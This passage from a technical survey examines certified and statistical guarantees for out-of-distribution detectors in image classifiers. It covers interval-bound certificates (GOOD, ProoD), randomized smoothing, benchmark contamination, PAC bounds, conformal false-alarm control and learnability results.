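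Adversarial training can do much better than certified training at 8/255, as ATD suggests, but several adversarially trained detectors do no better or do far worse. On CIFAR-100 images attacked at 8/255, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUC of 47.6% for the adversarially trained ALOE, using ten attack steps. The retrained GOOD80, a certified detector, kept 51.6% under the much stronger set of attacks that Meinke and colleagues used.

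### What stands in the way of larger radii

Interval bounds get looser as the input box grows. For ProoD on house numbers, the gap between the guaranteed and adversarial AUC rises from 0.8 points at a perturbation radius of 0.01 to 3.9 points at 8/255. A perfect verifier could therefore raise this network's guaranteed AUC at 8/255 by at most 3.9 points, which would leave it close to guessing.

The effect on training is more serious, because wider boxes make it harder to keep the network from collapsing to uniform predictions. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose their settings largely for reliable training. On MNIST, where the radius is 0.3, they had to reduce the weight of the outlier loss to 0.3 because higher weights made training unstable without improving the results.

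**Dimension.** For smoothing, the difficulty is the factor $\sqrt{d}$. Take again an outlier with a smoothed confidence of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, for which the certified $l_2$ radius is $0.84\,\sigma$. To cover the whole $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the noise must satisfy

$$\sigma \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{0.84}.$$

For a CIFAR image and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives $\sigma = 0.66$, or 168 brightness levels. For $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it gives $\sigma = 2.1$, about twice the range from black to white. Noise that strong hides most of a small photograph, so the detector could hardly tell normal images from outliers.

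Larger images need even more noise, with $\sigma = 4.6$ for a Restricted ImageNet photograph at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but they also tolerate more. Averaging blocks of $7 \times 7$ pixels shrinks a $224 \times 224$ image to $32 \times 32$ and reduces independent noise by a factor of seven, from 4.6 back to 0.66. Higher resolution therefore does not make the problem harder if coarse content is enough for detection, but it does not solve it either.

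**Normal inputs inside the ball.** The last obstacle is that the ball around an out-of-distribution input can contain normal inputs, and better proofs cannot change this. For example, a grey image with every value at 0.3 shows no digit, but its $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3 contains every MNIST digit dimmed to 60% of its brightness, with the background at 0 and strokes at up to 0.6. These digits are still easy to read, but a detector with certified low confidence over the whole ball would have to reject all of them.

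A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a mid-grey image contains a copy of every photograph with its contrast reduced to $2\varepsilon$ of the original. At a radius of 0.01, the copy has 2% of the original contrast and is practically invisible. At 8/255 it has 6%, or 16 levels between the darkest and brightest possible values. At 0.1 it has 20%, which is enough to recognise many subjects, so a certificate of that radius around plain grey would require the detector to reject faint but recognisable pictures of its own classes.

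Some test outliers overlap with the normal data even at a radius of zero. Azizmalayeri and colleagues include a collection of bird photographs among their outliers for CIFAR-10 and treat them as close to the normal data, although CIFAR-10 has a class for birds. A classifier that confidently labels one of these photographs as a bird is correct, so a certificate of low confidence around that photograph would certify an error.

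## What guarantees around known outliers say about new kinds of input

A certificate limits what an attacker can do to a known outlier, but a deployed detector will also receive inputs that nobody anticipated. Karunanayake and colleagues treat these as two kinds of change. A semantic shift changes what an input shows, as when a new class appears, while a covariate shift changes how it looks. Adversarial perturbations are the least visible form of covariate shift. A small perturbation ball around one image covers covariate shifts, but a new kind of input is a semantic shift.

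### Three separate claims

Anyone with the network's weights can compute a certificate around any image. Interval arithmetic needs only a starting box, so the proof is equally valid whether the image comes from the training set, a test set or a new photo.

A certified limit can be correct but too high to be useful, so its usefulness has to be measured. GOOD100's limits for a digit classifier are low enough to be useful around greyscale photographs, but they average 99.2% around handwritten letters.

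A certificate for one image applies only within the ball around that image, and no theorem behind GOOD or ProoD implies that the certified upper limits on confidence will be low for a new kind of input.

Certifying inputs as they arrive does not solve this. The certified upper limit on the score is never lower than the score at the centre of the ball, so every input the detector accepts has a limit above the threshold, whether it is a normal picture or a disguised outlier. A useful certificate would have to be centred on the original outlier, which the operator never sees.

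Statistics can extend the results to unexamined images from the same source. ProoD's discriminator, used alone, provably rejects 32.2% of 400 aircraft photographs at its usual threshold, even if an attacker alters each one within a radius of 0.01. If further aircraft photographs are independent draws from the same source, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the discriminator provably rejects at least 26% of them. This calculation treats the threshold as fixed and does not apply to other kinds of input, such as helicopters or X-rays.

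### Transfer to other datasets

Guarantees have carried over to datasets that supplied no training outliers, which is a reason to expect more than this. Bitterwolf and colleagues wanted their training outliers to include basically any image a classifier could meet, so they used 80 Million Tiny Images as a stand-in for all natural images. GOOD then had useful limits on several other datasets, most clearly when house numbers were the normal data.

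ProoD's guarantees also carry over, though unevenly. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with OpenImages as the training outliers.

| Test outliers | Clean AUC | Guaranteed AUC at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 99.2% | 82.2% |
| Places365 | 99.9% | 58.7% |
| Textures | 99.9% | 57.6% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 93.8% | 57.5% |
| New pictures from OpenImages | 99.8% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.1% |
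| Smooth noise | 99.9% | 38.2% |
| Uniform noise | 99.9% | 35.0% |

The guarantees range from 35.0% to 82.2%, and the clean AUC does not predict which will be high.

The guarantee is weaker for new OpenImages pictures than for scenes or textures, even though the training outliers came from OpenImages. Restricted ImageNet shows the same pattern, with a guaranteed AUC of 50.1% on new pictures from the source of the training outliers and 67.4% on aircraft. Training on outliers from a source therefore doesn't ensure a strong guarantee for new pictures from it. Similarity to the normal data probably matters more, since a large collection of everyday photographs is likely to include many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10.

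Noise is a better test of novelty because the training outliers were photographs. ProoD's discriminator for CIFAR-100 has an AUC of 29.6% on smooth noise before any attack, so it usually scores the noise as more normal than a real CIFAR-100 image. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, it accepts all the smooth noise. The discriminator for Restricted ImageNet does too, despite an AUC of 81.0%. The complete ProoD detector still rejects at least 96.6% of unaltered smooth noise on each of the three tasks because its classifier has low confidence on those images. But the guarantee depends on the discriminator, which fails on them even without an attack.

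GOOD100, which also trained only on photographs, has a guaranteed AUC of 99.0% on uniform noise for CIFAR-10. So two certified methods can behave in opposite ways on the same unfamiliar kind of input, and no one could have predicted this from either proof.

### Dependence on the training outliers

Meinke and colleagues trained ProoD for CIFAR-10 with each of the two large outlier collections, which shows how much depends on that choice.

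| Test outliers | Clean AUC: Tiny Images, OpenImages | Guaranteed AUC: Tiny Images, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 96.0%, 89.8% | 41.9%, 46.1% |
| SVHN | 99.5%, 98.3% | 48.8%, 53.3% |
| LSUN Classroom | 99.6%, 100.0% | 47.6%, 58.3% |
| Smooth noise | 99.7%, 99.9% | 55.8%, 38.2% |

OpenImages gives better guarantees on the three sets of photographs and a much worse guarantee on noise. The differences are too large to be chance variation between training runs, at least for CIFAR-100, where the standard deviation over five runs was 0.8 points.

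The clean result on CIFAR-100 depends even more on the source of the outliers. A plain classifier trained without outliers has an AUC of 90.0% on this task, and training ProoD with OpenImages did not improve on that. Outlier exposure with OpenImages reached only 91.1%.

A likely reason is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers remove the CIFAR images before training, but the remaining pictures come from the same source. The 96.0% therefore measures how well ProoD recognises new pictures from a familiar source and may overstate its performance on unfamiliar outliers.

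OpenImages photographs have to be shrunk to CIFAR's size, so a network could also learn to recognise traces of the shrinking rather than what the photographs show. This would fit the near-perfect clean AUCs on Places365, textures and classrooms, which are also shrunken photographs, and the lower AUCs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images. Meinke and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Because some training outliers show normal classes, GOOD exempts the pictures most like the normal data from its worst-case loss. The training therefore requires the least robustness where near outliers are likely to occur.

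All this requires a broad collection of outliers. Meinke and colleagues list the need for suitable training outliers as a limitation of ProoD and of the methods they compared it with. Everyday photographs are easy to collect in bulk, but it is less clear what would serve as training outliers for medical scans.

### How new the test outliers are

Many test outliers come from a new dataset but show subjects that also appear in the training outliers. The training outliers for Restricted ImageNet come from the rest of ImageNet and include airliners and sports cars, so the aircraft and car datasets used for testing mostly contain new pictures of subjects seen in training. Tiny Images has a similar problem because its creators collected pictures for a very large list of English nouns, which probably includes most of the classes in CIFAR-100.

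Other test outliers contain objects from the classes the detector is supposed to treat as familiar. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) inspected 400 random images from each outlier set commonly used with ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% of those from Species (a collection of plants, animals and fungi) and 25.6% of those from Textures. In one picture of an empty desert road, a strong network correctly recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, but the benchmark counted this as an error and credited a weaker network that missed the pole with detecting an outlier.

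Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image for objects from ImageNet's classes. They also made "unit tests", simple synthetic images that could resemble the output of a failing camera. Many detectors struggled with these, especially those that did well on photographs. This is further evidence that success on one kind of outlier does not necessarily carry over to another. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar pattern across 56 networks and 21 detectors. Results varied more for digits, clothing and synthetic images, which are the least like ImageNet, than for outliers close to it.

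A clean benchmark still cannot represent every future input. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein note that nobody can randomly sample all the concepts that might turn up after deployment, so they chose varied and difficult classes by hand. The statistical argument that works for more aircraft photographs does not work for new kinds of object, because there is no population of such kinds to sample from.

A more recent benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), takes its outliers from ImageNet itself, so a detector cannot rely on differences in how the images were collected. It started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Annotators agreed that 655 of them were outliers, showing an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.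 Another 962 did contain an object from one of those classes, and 980 remained ambiguous.

Every tested combination of network and detector accepted at least 51% of these outliers, unaltered, at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. For the best supervised detectors, the rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. A guaranteed false positive rate can't be lower than the rate on unaltered images, so the guaranteed rate for any of these detectors would also be at least 51%. GOOD and ProoD both predate NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, and the tasks in their experiments have at most 100 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

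### Covering the space of images

One might hope to close the gap by certifying enough outliers. For images the size of CIFAR's, this is hopeless. A ball of radius 0.01 spans 0.02 of the range of each colour value, so covering the range of one value takes 50 balls side by side. With 3,072 values, covering the whole space takes

$$50^{3072} \approx 10^{5219}$$

balls, and no arrangement needs fewer. The balls around 80 million training outliers would cover at most one part in $10^{5211}$ of the space. A radius of 8/255 reduces the number needed to $16^{3072}$, or about $10^{3699}$. Even for MNIST's 784 values and its radius of 0.3, the number is $2^{784}$, about $10^{236}$.

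Almost all of this space consists of images that look like static, and natural images occupy a tiny part of it. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and a photograph's appearance depends on factors such as its subject, lighting and viewpoint. If $m$ numbers could describe every natural image, and 50 steps along each were enough to cover them, the total would fall to $50^m$.

This reply greatly reduces the number of balls needed, but not enough to make full coverage practical. In that simplified case, 80 million images would be enough for $m = 4$, which needs 6.25 million balls, but not for $m = 5$, which needs 312.5 million. Natural images surely vary in many more than five ways. So when a guarantee carries over to a new dataset, it is because the network has generalised and its certified limit happens to be low around images far from every training outlier, not because the training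 balls already covered the dataset. The coverage argument rules out a proof by listing cases, but this kind of generalisation is still possible.

Using one large region instead of many balls does not help either. Interval arithmetic could bound the score over the whole space of images, but that space includes normal images, which should score high. A useful proof would need a formal description of everything that is not normal. Nobody has such a description for photographs, and if one existed, it could be used directly as a detector.

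### A search with no starting image

The reply about natural images also assumes that inputs are natural, but an attacker who can upload any file doesn't have to use a natural image. They can start from static or plain grey and change the image freely until the detector accepts it, whether or not the result looks like anything. The search can use the whole input space, including the parts that the reply leaves out.

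Ball certificates barely restrict this search. Every valid image is within 0.5 of mid-grey in the $l_\infty$ norm, so fifty steps of 0.01 can turn mid-grey into any image. A certificate around the starting point covers only the first step. To stop the search, the certified limits would have to stay low along every path that avoids normal images, which is the same coverage problem.

Few tests of certified detectors search for accepted inputs in this way. Meinke and colleagues came closest with ProoD. They found no direction in which confidence stayed high, but they searched far outside the range of valid images. Low scores there do not rule out an accepted nonsense image whose pixel values lie between black and white. If a system receives pictures only from its own camera, such an image may be hard to produce, and the reply about natural images is stronger.

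A related difficulty explains why Meinke and colleagues use a worst-case AUC that averages over the outliers. They considered taking the worst case over all outliers as well:

$$\Pr\Big[S(x) > \max_{z}\;\max_{z'\in B(z,\varepsilon)} S(z')\Big].$$

They rejected this version as uninteresting because a single outlier with high confidence would bring it close to zero. Suppose ten of twenty normal images score 0.99 and the rest score 0.80 or less, while five outliers score between 0.20 and 0.90. Only the ten normal images at 0.99 score above the highest-scoring outlier, so this measure is 50% even without perturbations. One more outlier at 0.995 would reduce it to zero, even if the detector gave low scores to a million others.

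Nearly all detectors would score zero on the worst-case measure, so it is not useful for comparing them. But the worst outlier is what matters when an attacker can choose any starting image. The averaged measure describes an attacker who must start from a randomly chosen outlier.

### Guarantees on detection rates and false alarms

Other guarantees cover error rates instead of balls around individual inputs. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) bounds the share of outliers that a detector catches. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability and up to a small error. The paper's example is a classifier for freshwater insects that will be given species missing from its training data.

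The method needs a clean sample with only known species and an unlabelled sample in which a share $\alpha$ belongs to new ones. An existing detector gives every insect an anomaly score, which here is higher for stranger inputs. Let $F_0$, $F_m$ and $F_a$ be the shares of clean, mixed and new-species insects with scores up to $u$. Since the mixed sample combines the other two groups,

$$F_a(u) = \frac{F_m(u) - (1-\alpha)F_0(u)}{\alpha}.$$

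Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, and 90% of the clean sample and 82% of the mixed sample score below $u$. Then $F_a(u) = (0.82 - 0.81)/0.1 = 10\%$. A threshold at $u$ therefore catches 90% of the insects from new species and wrongly flags 10% of those from known species. We can calculate this without labelling any of the new insects.

Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies sampling errors. If the mixed share were 83% instead of 82%, the estimate of missed insects would double to 20%. With a target detection rate of 95%, the theorem requires about 315,000 insects in each sample to guarantee a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence when $\alpha$ is 10%, and about 35 million when $\alpha$ is 1%. In experiments, the method often needed much less data.

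The detection guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the underlying detector, but a bad detector produces more false alarms. On six standard datasets, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and they were higher on images. An upper bound on $\alpha$ is enough for the guarantee, but overestimating $\alpha$ by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 33.6 points.

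Future outliers must come from the same fixed distribution as those in the mixed sample, which is a strict assumption. They may belong to unnamed classes, but the system has already received examples of them. Liu and colleagues point out that the assumption is unsuitable for adversarial settings, where an attacker can change the distribution at will.

Conformal methods control the other kind of error, in which a detector flags a normal input. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows how to set the threshold from held-out normal data so that the chance of a false alarm is at most a chosen $\alpha$. With 999 held-out inputs and a target of 5%, the detector flags a new input if it scores below the 50th lowest held-out score. A normal input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined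 ranking, so the chance that it ranks among the lowest 50 is 5%.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) warns that this guarantee is weak because it holds only on average over all possible held-out sets. An unlucky set can give a false alarm rate above 5% for as long as the detector uses it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee that accounts for this, and also bounds any detector's false alarm rate at all thresholds simultaneously. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the exact distribution of the false alarm rate to choose a safer threshold. In the example, using the 41st lowest score instead of the 50th keeps the rate at or below 5% with at least 90% probability.

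Conformal control of false alarms needs no assumption about outliers because it does not guarantee that they will be detected. A detector that flags 5% of all inputs at random meets a 5% limit on false alarms but misses 95% of outliers. The guarantee also does not cover attacks on normal inputs, because the altered images no longer come from the same distribution as the held-out images.

### When detection is learnable at all

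Learning theory addresses new kinds of input more directly. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the group's 2022 conference paper and analyzes when a detector can learn from normal data alone. The analysis starts with a set of possible pairs of distributions, one for normal inputs and one for outliers. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best possible performance for every pair as the training data grow.

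Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable without restrictions on the possible worlds, because different worlds can produce the same training sample. A picture missing from that sample may be normal in one world and an outlier in another. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

Fang and colleagues show that, even if normal inputs and outliers never overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Stored images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible files of CIFAR's size, so the result is of little practical help. They also have positive results, including for images where the outliers differ clearly from the normal data in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

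*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that OOD detection is learnable if every outlier is more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from every possible normal input. The paper's general procedure accepts an input only if it could not be an outlier in any scenario consistent with the training sample. When $\tau$ is known, the procedure accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects everything else.

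As long as the assumption holds, this rule never accepts an outlier, even one of a new kind. It uses balls around normal inputs, whereas the earlier approach used balls around outliers. Its only errors are then false alarms on normal inputs that are too far from every training example. More data reduces these errors, but Garov and Chaudhuri can put an upper limit in advance on how much is needed only if the normal inputs lie within a region of bounded size.

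The coverage problem therefore also affects normal inputs. If $\tau$ were 0.01 in the $l_\infty$ norm, the rule would reject almost every new photograph of a dog, since hardly any two photographs match that closely. With a larger $\tau$, the rule would accept more dogs, but the assumption would be less likely to hold, because a cat and an unfamiliar animal can look very similar. Distances between a network's internal features may separate normal inputs from outliers better than distances between pixels, but that gap would depend on the trained network, and nobody can check it for outliers that have not yet appeared.

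The table compares what each guarantee requires.

| Guarantee | What it limits | What it assumes about outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate on a ball | The score near one outlier | Someone has the original outlier, and the change stays within the radius |
| Far-away guarantee | Confidence far from the training data | They are far enough away |
| PAC bound (Liu and colleagues) | The share of outliers missed | They come from a fixed distribution already present in an unlabelled sample, in a share with a known upper bound |
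| Conformal control | The share of normal inputs flagged | Nothing, and it does not bound missed outliers |
| Learnability with a gap (Garov and Chaudhuri) | The total error, given enough data | They are all more than $\tau$ from every normal input |

### The strongest case for ball certificates

Many attackers are limited in which images they can submit. Someone who wants to get a particular forbidden picture past a filter must start from that picture and keep it recognisable, so the changes have to be small. If the operator has a list of such pictures, it can certify each one before deployment with little compute. No attack within the radius will work on a picture whose limit is below the threshold. The guarantee doesn't need to cover new kinds of input here, because the list defines what the system has to reject.

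A certificate can also be combined with sampling, as in the aircraft example, to bound the share of future outliers from a known source that the detector still flags under every small attack. The PAC bound covers future outliers but not attacks on them, and conformal control covers neither. Apart from ball certificates, the guarantees compared here give no useful protection to an ordinary photograph that an attacker has slightly changed.

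Evidence from new datasets strengthens this case but does not prove it. Training for low limits around web pictures has produced low limits around other photographs, and GOOD100 separated unaltered letters from digits without training on letters. Even if nobody can predict which kinds of input a detector will handle, an operator who thinks of a new kind can measure the limits for it immediately, without wondering whether a better attack exists.

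### The strongest case against them

Detectors make errors on new kinds of input even without an attacker. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, they accept more than half of the unaltered outliers, which are errors at radius zero. Certificates cannot correct these errors, and training for certificates can make them worse. For example, GOOD100 separates unaltered CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images much less well than a plain classifier. An operator who mainly expects unfamiliar inputs would be better off with the plain classifier.

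Certifying most outliers may still give little protection against an attacker who can choose among many starting images, because only one has to work. If a detector certifiably rejects 99% of outliers and an attacker tries 100 independent ones, there is a 63% chance that at least one lacks a useful certificate. Such an outlier might still be safe if the proof is loose, but ProoD's proofs are tight. Its discriminator lacks a useful certificate for 67.8% of the aircraft photographs, and attacks got 66.5% of the photographs accepted.

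These objections seem decisive for new kinds of input, because the certificate depends on an example of the outlier and none is available. They matter little when the detector only has to reject a fixed list of forbidden pictures, and a low certified limit is useful there.
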